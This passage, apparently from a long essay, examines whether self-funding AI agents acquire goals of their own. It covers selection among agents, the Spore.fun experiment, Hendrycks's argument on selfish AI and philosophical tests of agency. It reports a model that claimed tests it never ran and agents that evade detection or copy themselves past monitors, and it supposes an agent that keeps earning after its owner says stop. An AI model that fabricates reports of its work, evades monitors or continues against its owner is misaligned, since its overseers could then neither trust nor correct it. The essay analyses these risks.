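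In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a piece of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine what happens over decades to an agent whose owner has died. At first it carries on as before. Then model changes, edits and memories accumulate with nobody to correct them, and the market rewards some and punishes others. Eventually the owner's objective no longer describes what the agent does, and only what keeps it funded remains. They conclude that the agent has then developed purposes of its own, at least in its behaviour. The drift seems plausible whether or not that conclusion follows, and it doesn't require the agent to rewrite its goal.

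### Selection when no agent changes

A population can become less honest even if no agent in it changes. This requires the same three conditions as natural selection in biology: agents differ (variation), children resemble their parents (inheritance), and some kinds leave more children than others (unequal reproduction). If agents pay for their children out of their earnings, as in Wen's plan for automatons, the third condition holds whenever one kind earns more.

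The replicator equation describes what happens next. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of all instances that belong to variant *i*, and *f*ᵢ the growth rate of that variant. The average growth rate of the population is *f̄* = Σ *x*ⱼ*f*ⱼ, in which each variant counts in proportion to its share. Then:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

A variant's share grows if it grows faster than the average and shrinks if it grows more slowly. The share changes faster when the gap between the variant's growth rate and the average is large, and when the variant already has a substantial share. In weekly steps, the new share is the old share multiplied by the variant's growth factor and divided by the average growth factor.

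Suppose 1% of instances sell research reports with invented findings. They save the cost of doing the research, so their number grows by 10% a week, while the number of honest instances grows by 5%. The average growth factor in the first week is 0.01 × 1.10 + 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0505. The dishonest share therefore rises from 1% to 1% × 1.10/1.0505, or about 1.05%, which hardly anyone would notice.

The population starts with 99 honest instances for every dishonest one, and the ratio of dishonest to honest instances grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each week. The two groups are equal in size when (1.10/1.05)ᵗ = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 weeks.

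| Week | Dishonest share at 10% growth | Dishonest share if takedowns cut growth to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 52 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 99 | 50% | 0.15% |
| 156 | 93% | 0.05% |

No real population would grow like this for long. If it started with 1,000 instances, it would have about 250,000 after 99 weeks, all competing for the same customers. But selection depends on the difference between the groups' growth rates, not on their overall growth. If crowding reduced the rates to 6% and 1%, the groups would be equal after about 95 weeks instead of 99.

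Cadotte points out that safety tests of an honest and a dishonest instance will give the same results in week 99 as in week 0, because neither instance has changed. Yet the share of jobs that end in fraud has risen from 1% to 50%, if dishonest instances cheat on every job, honest ones never do, and all of them do the same number of jobs. A population can therefore exceed a limit on average harm even if each kind of agent behaves exactly as it did in the test.

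### What takedowns can and can't do

The dishonest group's share shrinks if hosts and platforms remove enough of its instances to cut its growth from 10% to 3%, below the honest group's 5%. Takedowns have this effect only if they target dishonest instances, because removing the same fraction of both groups slows the population's growth without affecting its make-up.

The number of dishonest agents can grow even as their share shrinks. In a starting population of 1,000, the ten dishonest instances would grow to about 187 in 99 weeks, while the honest agents would multiply even faster. The takedowns would reduce the number of dishonest instances only if they pushed that group's growth rate below zero.

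Takedowns also select for instances that hosts can't detect. Cadotte compares them to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose one in a hundred dishonest instances uses an undetectable version of the tactic and keeps growing at 10% a week. This group starts at 0.01% of the population and takes about 198 weeks to match the honest instances in number. Takedowns have doubled the time this takes, which is useful, but the dishonest instances still catch up unless detection improves in the meantime.

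The calculation also assumes that honest instances stay honest, but experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that some might not. If one in a thousand honest instances picks up the dishonest tactic each week, the dishonest share rises from 1% to a little over 5% and stays there instead of falling towards zero, even with takedowns holding that group's own growth at 3%. Cadotte describes a similar case, in which monitors remove unauthorised copies so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, but their number still grows because the growing authorised population keeps producing new ones.

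These growth rates are invented. They show that small differences can matter a great deal over a year or two, but not that dishonest agents grow faster.

### Spore.fun, an experiment with real money

Spore.fun is the closest thing to a real test. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala, the network of sealed computers, launched it on 25 December 2024 and advertised it as "Hunger Games for AI agents". Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for about four months for their paper *Spore in the Wild*. They collected more than 17,000 posts by the original agent, examined the blockchain records and interviewed two of the main developers.

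Each agent first issued its own token on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens. It then posted on X to attract buyers and paid for its computing with the money it raised. If its tokens reached a total market value of $500,000, it could create child agents. If they didn't reach this value within a set period, such as two weeks, it shut itself down. Each child inherited a file of settings, such as how often to post or how to phrase a prompt, with random changes. The experiment was therefore designed to have variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

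The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. The next generation had six members, the one after that four, and the last only one. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were gone and only the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Thirteen descendants are too few to show which traits helped. The prices of such tokens also depend on fashion. One developer recalled that the market was so hot that investors put money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they appeared, before the agents had done much to earn it. Hu and Rong also mention a later "meme-coin winter", a general slump in joke tokens, which may explain the decline better than anything the agents did. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) lists both the market and online attention among the pressures on these agents. An agent that sold translations would face very different pressures.

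Adam and Eve had identical code and ran on the same language model, but they reacted differently when a developer suggested letting people contribute traits to their children. Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to two weeks of different conversations on X, which left the agents with different memories, rather than to any conscious decision. Memory probably played a part, but language models also give different answers to the same question by chance, and comparing two agents can't separate the two causes.

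Tong turned these posts into a lasting difference by writing a memo, "Adam-left / Eve-right", which set different rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would compete without protection, while Eve's would accept proposals from people and set aside fixed portions of their money. Hu and Rong describe the outcome as a kind of cultural speciation, although a person wrote the rules that separated the lines.

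Humans intervened in other ways too, although one of the project's rules was that only AI may create AI. Automated traders, known as snipers, watched the parents' wallets and bought up each new child's token as soon as it appeared, leaving little for ordinary buyers. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out Generation 1, presumably meaning its first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived. The developers then changed the software so that a parent spread its money over seven launches and kept the one least affected by sniping. When buyers complained, the developers switched to a series of trial launches at random times. Hu and Rong compare the sequence to an arms race between predators and prey, but the developers, not the agents, devised these defences.

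People also helped choose the variants. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that holders of a parent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. And the developers had built in a kill switch. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need so much protection are really evolving in the wild, or in "a heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium". The second description fits better. Spore.fun showed that agents can issue tokens, pay for their computing and start children according to fixed rules, but not that selection made them better at surviving.

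### Does competition favour selfish AI?

The best-known argument about selection among AI systems is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that altruism evolves only in limited circumstances, which he thinks AI development doesn't provide. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise let people decide which systems survive. The most influential future AI agents could therefore have selfish tendencies. Selfish systems are also more likely to take control away from people, which in turn allows more selfish behaviour.

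"Selfish" has a special meaning here. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans, and stresses that these traits don't require malicious intent. An AI that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs counts as selfish, even if it doesn't know what a human is. This makes the argument easier to accept but also weaker. By that definition, a cheap and honest translation program is selfish if it puts translators out of work, and the power loom was arguably selfish too. To conclude that competition will produce agents that deceive or exploit people, one must also assume that deception and exploitation are profitable.

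Hendrycks wrote about AI development in general, where companies and customers still choose which systems to keep. Self-funding agents would fit his argument better, because an agent that earns more than it spends can keep running even if nobody wants it. He grants that the argument depends on competition, which unprecedented global coordination could prevent.

Software, unlike DNA, can be copied exactly, and a parent agent can compare the child's code with its own, bit by bit. If all copies are identical, selection can't favor one over another, so a cautious developer could use exact copying to limit selection. The market could still select among lineages from different developers, because those would still differ. Copies of an agent with a memory also start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. A developer could prevent this by wiping the memory regularly, but the agent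 would then lose what it had learned about its customers.

It also matters who chooses the variants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the researchers decided what counted as success, like dog breeders, who can select for gentleness. For most AI systems today, this seems to me a strong reply to Hendrycks.

This argument is much weaker when developers compete with one another, since a developer whose careful agents earn less may give up or copy a less careful rival. It doesn't apply at all to a lineage of agents whose developer has left, because only the market then selects among them.

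Markets can reward honesty, however. Suppose new customers are hard to find and each job pays $20. A dishonest agent spends $1 on a worthless result and makes $19, but the customer never returns. An honest agent spends $15 and makes only $5 per job, but its customers come back. If they place four orders on average, it makes $20 per customer and grows faster than the dishonest agent. If they place three, it makes $15 and grows more slowly. The outcome depends on whether customers can recognise bad work, need the service again and can warn each other. The ERC-8004 register has many fake reviewers, so it would do little to help customers warn each other.

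Where users pay to keep an agent running, as they mostly do on iLands, selection would favour agents that people grow fond of more than it would favour honest work or fraud. An agent could do well in such a market without ever finding a customer for its work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls a related danger "survival of the most addictive".

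## Tests of agency that look at goals and behaviour

Selection can make a lineage look as if it is trying to earn money, even if each instance only follows fixed rules. A single agent program that writes to possible customers may be trying to earn money, or it may just be producing text that its prompt makes likely. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests of whether a system acts for a goal. Most of these tests don't depend on who pays for the system, so they are useful for checking the idea that having a wallet makes a tool an agent.

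### Acting for a reason

Suppose you turn on the light at home and alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You did both things, but only the first on purpose. The standard view of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963), counts an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description, such as "turning on the light". In the early version of the view, acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which combines a goal (you wanted to see) with a belief about how to reach it (the switch works the light). On this view, an agent is a being that can act in this way.

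An iLands agent that emails a stranger to offer a portrait for $20 seems to meet a test of agency based on goals and beliefs. Its goal would be to earn credits, and it would believe that the email might bring in a customer. If the email annoys the stranger, the agent did that unintentionally.

The New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)* explains Anscombe's view that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, and that the answer gives the person's reason. A language model will readily answer that question, but it produces the answer in the same way as the rest of its text, and the answer may have nothing to do with what led to the action. The model in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes reported tests it had never run, and it could make up a reason in the same way.

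Davidson's account is stricter because it requires the reason to cause the action. On this causal theory, which became the standard one, desires, beliefs or intentions must bring about the action "in the right way". Suppose an agent program writes in its notes that it should shut down an old server to save money, and a bug then runs that line as a command. The note causes the shutdown, but the program didn't shut down the server on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such deviant causal chains as the most serious problem for the theory.

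To meet the causal theory's requirements, a language model would need internal states that represent its low balance and the chance of selling a portrait, and those states would have to cause the email. Nobody can establish this from the email alone. Davidson also thought that only beings with language can have beliefs and desires, which rules out dogs. It is disputed whether language models pass this test, because their text is fluent but may not amount to the linguistic competence he had in mind.

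### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we could tell whether a system has beliefs by how well we can predict it. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour using its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it is built to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires.

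Dennett considers a system a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". He regards belief as an objective fact about the system, but one we can find only by taking that stance and seeing how well it predicts.

The design stance is enough to predict some of Automaton's behaviour. When its balance falls to the "low_compute" tier, it switches to a cheaper model because the code tells it to. The code doesn't help much in predicting which job it will look for next. For that, it is more useful to assume that the automaton knows its balance, wants to stay solvent and has noticed that its last advertisement brought in nothing. If such predictions usually come true, then on Dennett's view the automaton has those beliefs and that desire, regardless of how the language model works internally.

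The stance can also reveal a goal other than the one a developer assigned. In 2025, Claude was supposed to run Anthropic's office shop at a profit, but employees talked it into giving discounts. Assuming that Claude wanted to please whoever was asking would have predicted its behaviour better than assuming it wanted to make a profit.

Dennett's standard is generous enough that he applies the strategy to clams, to a chess computer that won't take your knight because it would lose its rook, and to a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes an additional requirement, the unity condition, under which attributing a goal must group together behaviour that a mechanical explanation would not. For example, an animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation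 covers just those cases. A thermostat seems to fail this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. An agent that tries portraits, then translations, then research seems to meet it, because the explanation that the model produces likely text covers everything else the model writes too, not just these attempts.

Dennett and defenders of the causal theory would disagree about a program that chose its actions from an enormous list of prepared responses. If the list were good enough, we could predict the program well by using the intentional stance, but the program would lack the internal states that the causal theory requires. The two sides could also disagree about a system that represented its goal but made so many mistakes that nobody could predict its behaviour from that goal. Causal theorists could still count it as an agent, while Dennett would have little reason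 to.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Computer scientists have tried to turn such ideas into practical tests. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe stops the water well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

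Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right. It reaches the side it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

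If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The chances for left and right swap, so a mouse that wants cheese will start to go left.

Two further checks show what the mouse is responding to. If the experimenter makes its choice irrelevant, for example by carrying it to a random side, moving the cheese should no longer affect what it chooses. If the experimenter makes its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop responding to how slippery the ice is. That would show that it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese.

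Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that somebody has altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent on this definition.

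The same steps work for a trading bot that follows one fixed rule, buying when the ten-day average price rises above the fifty-day average and selling when it falls below. Suppose other traders learn to recognise the bot's orders, so that the price now drops whenever it buys. The bot keeps buying, so it fails the test. The bot together with a developer who watches the results and rewrites the rule would pass, but only while the developer keeps doing so.

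We could test a self-funding agent that sells translations by changing the market so that summaries pay and translations no longer do. If the agent notices and switches to summaries, it passes the first step. Next, we could keep its income the same whatever work it does. If its choice of work then stops following prices, it was choosing for the sake of the income.

We could test why an agent wants income by promising to pay its server bills permanently. If it then stops looking for customers, it was earning money to keep running. If it carries on, it either has income itself as a goal or wants the money for something else. This experiment would be easy to run on iLands, where one company controls all the credits, though the agents would have to believe the promise.

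Kenton and colleagues point out that a trained policy by itself usually fails their test, because it stops changing when training ends. The weights of a rented language model are fixed in the same way. But an agent program also has a memory and a prompt, which can contain information that its actions now have different effects. As long as it receives that information, the whole program can adapt, even though the model by itself cannot.

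A lineage of fixed-rule bots could also pass the test, because selection replaces rules that stop making money. The lineage changes even though no single bot does, much as a line of thermostats changes when its designers learn something new.

The method's result depends on what the experimenter includes in the model. If the model contains the agent's income but leaves out its server bill, income will appear to be the goal, even if the agent only wants to keep running. When two agents share a goal, the method also wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. If a developer and a program both pursue the same profit, it can't show whether they are partners or a person using a tool.

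### Comparing two explanations by Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses only observations of a system to compare two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Under an agent explanation, the system has a specific goal and mostly takes the best action for reaching it.

Let *M*_d be the probability that device explanations give to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the rules under consideration, and *M*_g the same average over all the goals. Each rule or goal has a weight, which can be smaller for longer descriptions, so that each additional bit of length halves it. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

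P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device explanations for the path of a triangle through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, it still counted as an agent, because a rule could hardly explain how it got to such an awkward place. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely. When it followed the walls, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a goal of avoiding walls.

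We can also apply the method to the thermostat, the trading bot and the self-funding agent, using invented figures. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose we observe 20 decisions by each and compare only the best rule with the best goal.

| System | Probability the best rule gives each decision | Probability the best goal gives each decision | Longer description | Probability that it is an agent |
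|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.99 | 0.99 | Neither | 50% |
| Trading bot | 0.99 | 0.60 | The rule, by 10 bits | 4% |
| Self-funding agent | 0.30 | 0.60 | The goal, by 10 bits | 99.9% |

A thermostat can be described by a rule, "heat when the room is too cold", or by a goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and non-agent.

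The trading bot's rule predicts its decisions much better than the goal of making a profit does, since a trader who wanted profit would often act differently. Over 20 decisions, the rule is (0.99/0.60)²⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the goal to produce the bot's behaviour. But the rule's extra length cuts this advantage by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaving odds of about 22 to 1 that the bot is a device.

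No short rule predicts the self-funding agent well. Assuming its goal is to earn money by selling translations makes each decision twice as probable as the best short rule does, so after 20 decisions the goal's advantage is 2²⁰, or about a million. Dividing by 1,024, because the goal takes longer to describe than the rule, leaves odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of an agent. A complete description of the program, including the language model's weights, would predict its decisions better still, but it would be billions of bits long, and it would take billions of observed decisions to make up for that length.

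Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the network that chose moves for AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The network can be described as a device, using a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, or more simply as an agent whose goal is to win. By itself, it would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. The two tests can therefore give different results for a system that is very good at reaching a goal but can't adapt.

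Kenton and colleagues criticise the Bayesian test because it considers only a system's behaviour, and so might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The test also has trouble with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the behaviour is already so simple that describing it in terms of a goal can't make the description simpler. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids, which are much simpler than the setting of a program that deals with customers.

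Some later work gives up the sharp division between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate the two in principle, since the same system can usually be interpreted in many ways. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead asks to what degree a system can be seen as pursuing a goal.

Having its own wallet affects a program's result on either test only if the wallet changes what the program does. If a sponsor paid the bills instead, and the program received the same prompt and made the same choices, both tests would give the same result.

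### The same program with and without a wallet

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person in between.
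- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

For example, someone using a search engine has to pick papers, read them and write a summary, while a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of such systems, attributes their special risks to the same four characteristics.

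Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on the physical world. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim to setting one's own goals without limit. Generality runs from doing one task to doing everything a human mind can do.

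Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. A self-driving Waymo car is rated 4, 4, 4 and 2 on the same measures, so it is more autonomous than Claude and has more effect on the physical world, but can do fewer kinds of things.

The scores below apply the published definitions to an invented program that has Claude's profile and writes research reports for clients. At first it has to ask its owner to approve and pay for every purchase. Then the owner gives it a wallet and changes nothing else.

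| Dimension | Without a wallet | With a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4, if the owner still steps in when something goes wrong |
| Efficacy | 3 | 3 with $20 in the wallet, perhaps 4 with $1 million |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 |
| Underspecification | High | No change |
| Directness of impact | Moderate | Higher |
| Goal-directedness | High | No change |
| Long-term planning | Moderate | No change, unless the program has to live on the money |

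Autonomy rises because the program no longer needs its owner's input for purchases. The score partly measures what the people around the program do, so if the owner then forgets about the program, it might reach level 5, performing all its tasks without oversight, without any change to its code.

Efficacy is harder to judge because an online payment needs no human intermediary but doesn't move a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still see a big difference between a financial adviser that only recommends trades and one that carries out transactions worth millions. Blockchain payments are also irreversible, which makes them more like physical actions. On that reading, a program's efficacy score depends on how much money it can spend.

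Goal complexity and generality stay the same because, as Allen and colleagues point out, a wallet doesn't make a language model more intelligent.

A program that must pay its own running costs, rather than just hold money, has to make decisions that depend on one another, such as saving for next week's server bill. Chan and colleagues call this long-term planning. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports experiments in which agents that needed energy to keep operating produced and exchanged resources without any economic instructions. The models had presumably learned a great deal about trade from human writing, so the result doesn't show that scarcity alone creates economic goals. But it does suggest that an agent may try to earn money even if the developer's prompt doesn't tell it to.

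The two scales differ over whether autonomy is part of agency. Chan and colleagues describe factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because they can work for a long time without an operator but do only what their makers intended. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count autonomy as a core property of an agent. Both would probably agree that the wallet makes the program more agentic, since it lets the program affect the world more directly. But the wallet mainly changes how much people control the program and what the program can do to them. It has little effect on the dimensions that concern goals, and none of the eight dimensions measures whose goals they are.

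### Tool AI and agent AI

An older debate was about whether AI should take actions at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a group of researchers who expected advanced AI to be extremely dangerous had overlooked a safer design, which he called tool AI. An agent AI works out which action would best serve its goal and carries it out, while a tool AI does the same calculation but only shows the user the result and the reasons for it. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route, but the driver decides whether to take it.

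The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push developers away from tools. A person who has to approve each decision is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its AI trade shares directly will beat one that waits for a human trader. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power. Even a developer who only wanted the best adviser would have a reason to build an agent.

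Gwern was largely right that AI would move from tools towards agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the software company Salesforce set itself a goal of one billion agents by the end of 2025, and programs such as Claude Code and OpenClaw now run commands as well as suggesting them. But companies still sell tools in Karnofsky's sense. The same language model can answer a question in a chat window, propose a command and wait for approval, or run the command at once. Whether it works as a tool or an agent now depends largely on its settings, which a user who is tired of approving commands can often change in a few seconds.

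Karnofsky's distinction is also narrower than the everyday one. An investor's trading program is an agent AI because it places its own trades, but it is still the investor's tool in the everyday sense. Qu and colleagues likewise call agent programs that depend on a sponsor "advanced software tools".

Gwern's argument about competition applies to wallets. If a program buys data for one cent at a time, having a person approve each purchase costs far more than the data, and a company that requires approval will lose to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to let programs pay for things themselves, as Wen wants, but not to let them keep the profits, because a company that lets its program spend freely still wants the money the program makes.

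## Whether economic independence gives an AI ends of its own

If a self-funding agent and a sponsored program behave the same way, tests based on goals and behaviour give the same result for both. Some philosophers of biology would object that behaviour isn't enough. They hold that a living thing has goals because it must act to keep existing, so it could matter a great deal whether a program has to earn its running costs. This is the best argument that economic independence gives an AI ends of its own.

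### How a bacterium comes to have goals

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description they consider uncontroversial: an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions from it. Individuality requires the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that nobody else has to decide what belongs to it. Interactional asymmetry requires it to be an active source of its interactions with those surroundings. Normativity requires it to regulate its activity by norms it generates itself, so that it can fail by its own standard and not just by an observer's.

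A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemical reactions set it apart from the water around it by producing the membrane and other parts that keep those reactions going. It steers by changing how its flagella rotate. Sugar is good for it, whatever anyone thinks, because its reactions stop without food.

Other cases fail one condition or another. A gas has no boundary except its container. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother does the warming, so the kitten is not the agent in that exchange. It can be an agent in others, because the definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time.

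Interactional asymmetry is the hardest condition to pin down. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in almost the same way, yet only the dive is an action. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the difference with three equations, in which *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*_Q(*S*, *E*)

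Δ*p* = *H*_T(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical because *S* and *E* each change in a way that depends on both. *Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact, and *p* for those conditions that the agent changes during a period *T*. The diver's muscles change *p* by lifting the diver off the ground, and gravity produces the rest of the movement. For an agent program, *S* would include its memory and its balance, *E* its customers, and *p* the marketplace it has chosen to join.

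The norms come from what Barandiaran and colleagues call precariousness. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who contrasted a substance that simply persists with an organism, which must keep acting to stay in existence. A bacterium can fail to find food, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. In systems like the bacterium, Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

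This theory belongs to the enactive approach, which explains minds through the activity of organisms that maintain themselves. But Barandiaran and colleagues would count any system with the right organisation as an agent, even if it isn't alive.

### Income as a metabolism

In their full definition, an individual is organised as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down by itself. A self-funding agent seems to fit. The program's loop calls the language model, the model's output becomes work that customers pay for, the payments rent the server, and the server runs the loop. If any of these stops, the others soon stop too. Hu and Fangting call this balance of income and spending a "digital metabolism".

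When a sponsor pays a program's bills, the money arrives whatever the program does, so its work does nothing to keep it running. Two programs with the same code, prompt and behaviour could therefore differ in whether they are agents, if one is economically independent and the other is sponsored. The goal-based tests can't detect this difference.

The argument covers only programs that earn enough to pay their own running costs, which excludes iLands agents as a group and the automatons that ran on Wen's credit cards.

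Philosophers who have applied the theory to language models conclude that the models are not agents. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model fails the individuality condition because people produce and maintain it, and the normativity condition because its training followed a standard that others set. It partly fails the asymmetry condition because it only reacts to prompts. They find that the usual additions that turn a model into an agent program, such as memory, planning and tools, help only with asymmetry. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) relies on their assessment and concludes that a conversation with a language model is not an interaction between two autonomous agents.

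However, Barandiaran and Almendros did not consider a program that pays its own bills, and this weakens part of their argument. Such a program still relies on people to run its server, but it pays them, much as city dwellers pay farmers for food.

The rest of their argument is harder to answer. A bacterium makes its own parts, while an agent program makes very few. People train the model and build the processors, and the program's code stays unchanged on the disk when nothing is running. Earning and spending keep the program running but don't produce it. An automaton that writes its own tools and notes does produce some of its parts, so the difference is a large one, but still one of degree.

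It is also unclear where such an individual begins and ends. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in a position paper that agent programs remain stateless even with memory and tools, which weakens the case for treating each one as the same agent over time. This seems too strong for a program whose notes affect what it does next month. But if an instance starts a copy that shares its wallet, each one's earnings help to keep the other running, so by the definition the pair looks more like one individual than two. If they have separate wallets, they look like two, whereas an animal's boundaries don't depend on how money is held.

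### Whose norm is "stay solvent"?

Conway Research gave Automaton its aim of staying solvent. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency excludes systems that only follow norms imposed from outside, such as a program that maximises a function somebody else has fixed. This looks like a decisive objection to treating an automaton as an agent.

An automaton didn't choose its norms, but neither did a bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues care about whether a norm now follows from how the system keeps itself going, and they accept that an agent's development can depend heavily on others. A developer could delete an automaton's instruction to earn money, but the automaton would still stop if it didn't pay. Its need to pay resembles the bacterium's need for sugar.

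An experimenter could give a self-funding agent a new prompt that tells it only to write poems, but leave its bills unchanged. This would separate the instruction to earn money from the need to earn it. If the agent writes poems until its money runs out, its only norm was the prompt. If it looks for paid work so that it can keep writing poems, solvency is a means to an end that somebody else chose, as recharging is for a delivery robot. If it neglects the poems and keeps earning even after its owner tells it to stop, we would have some evidence that it had acquired a norm of keeping itself going. But the model might only be imitating the people in its training text, who mostly prefer to survive.

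A shortage of sugar affects the bacterium's chemistry directly, whereas a shortage of money reaches Automaton's language model as a line of text that states the balance. If a bug reported $500 when the balance was $5, the model would probably carry on as if it had $500 until the server stopped. People can misread a bank statement too, but they still feel hunger directly.

### Bankruptcy and death

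Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt but can't die, because anyone can revive it with a payment, even decades later. If they are right, a self-funding agent needs to earn money only to keep running, because it would still exist while paused.

Some living things can pause as well. A tardigrade, a tiny animal often found in moss, can dry out until it has no detectable metabolism and recover years later when it gets wet. Nobody concludes from this that it never had goals. But an active tardigrade has to keep repairing itself, and even a dried one eventually deteriorates, whereas a stopped program needs no repair as long as somebody keeps its files or an exact copy of them.

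Developers could make an agent's shutdown permanent. *Mortality Architecture*, a draft specification for trading agents designed to be mortal, opens with a line from Jonas and gives each agent an economic, an epistemic and a random clock. A host that deletes a customer's files after a missed payment would have much the same effect. But if permanence determines whether a program has ends, the host could give ends to thousands of programs by cancelling its backups, without changing what any of them does. That would be a strange way for a program to acquire a purpose, though a defender of the enactive approach could accept it, since the theory concerns a system's organisation and not its behaviour.

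An agent living on a large windfall from a crypto token is about as independent as an agent can be, but it needs no income, so its work no longer helps keep it running. On the enactive view, because its existence is less precarious, it has a weaker claim to ends of its own than an agent that would always go bankrupt after two weeks of poor earnings.

None of this settles whether a program is conscious or has moral standing. Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent without assuming that it feels hunger. Many philosophers tie moral standing to the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, while others think that having goals might be enough. Proving that an iLands agent has the goal of earning credits would therefore not show that running out of them harms it in a way that matters morally.

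### Functions that nobody intended

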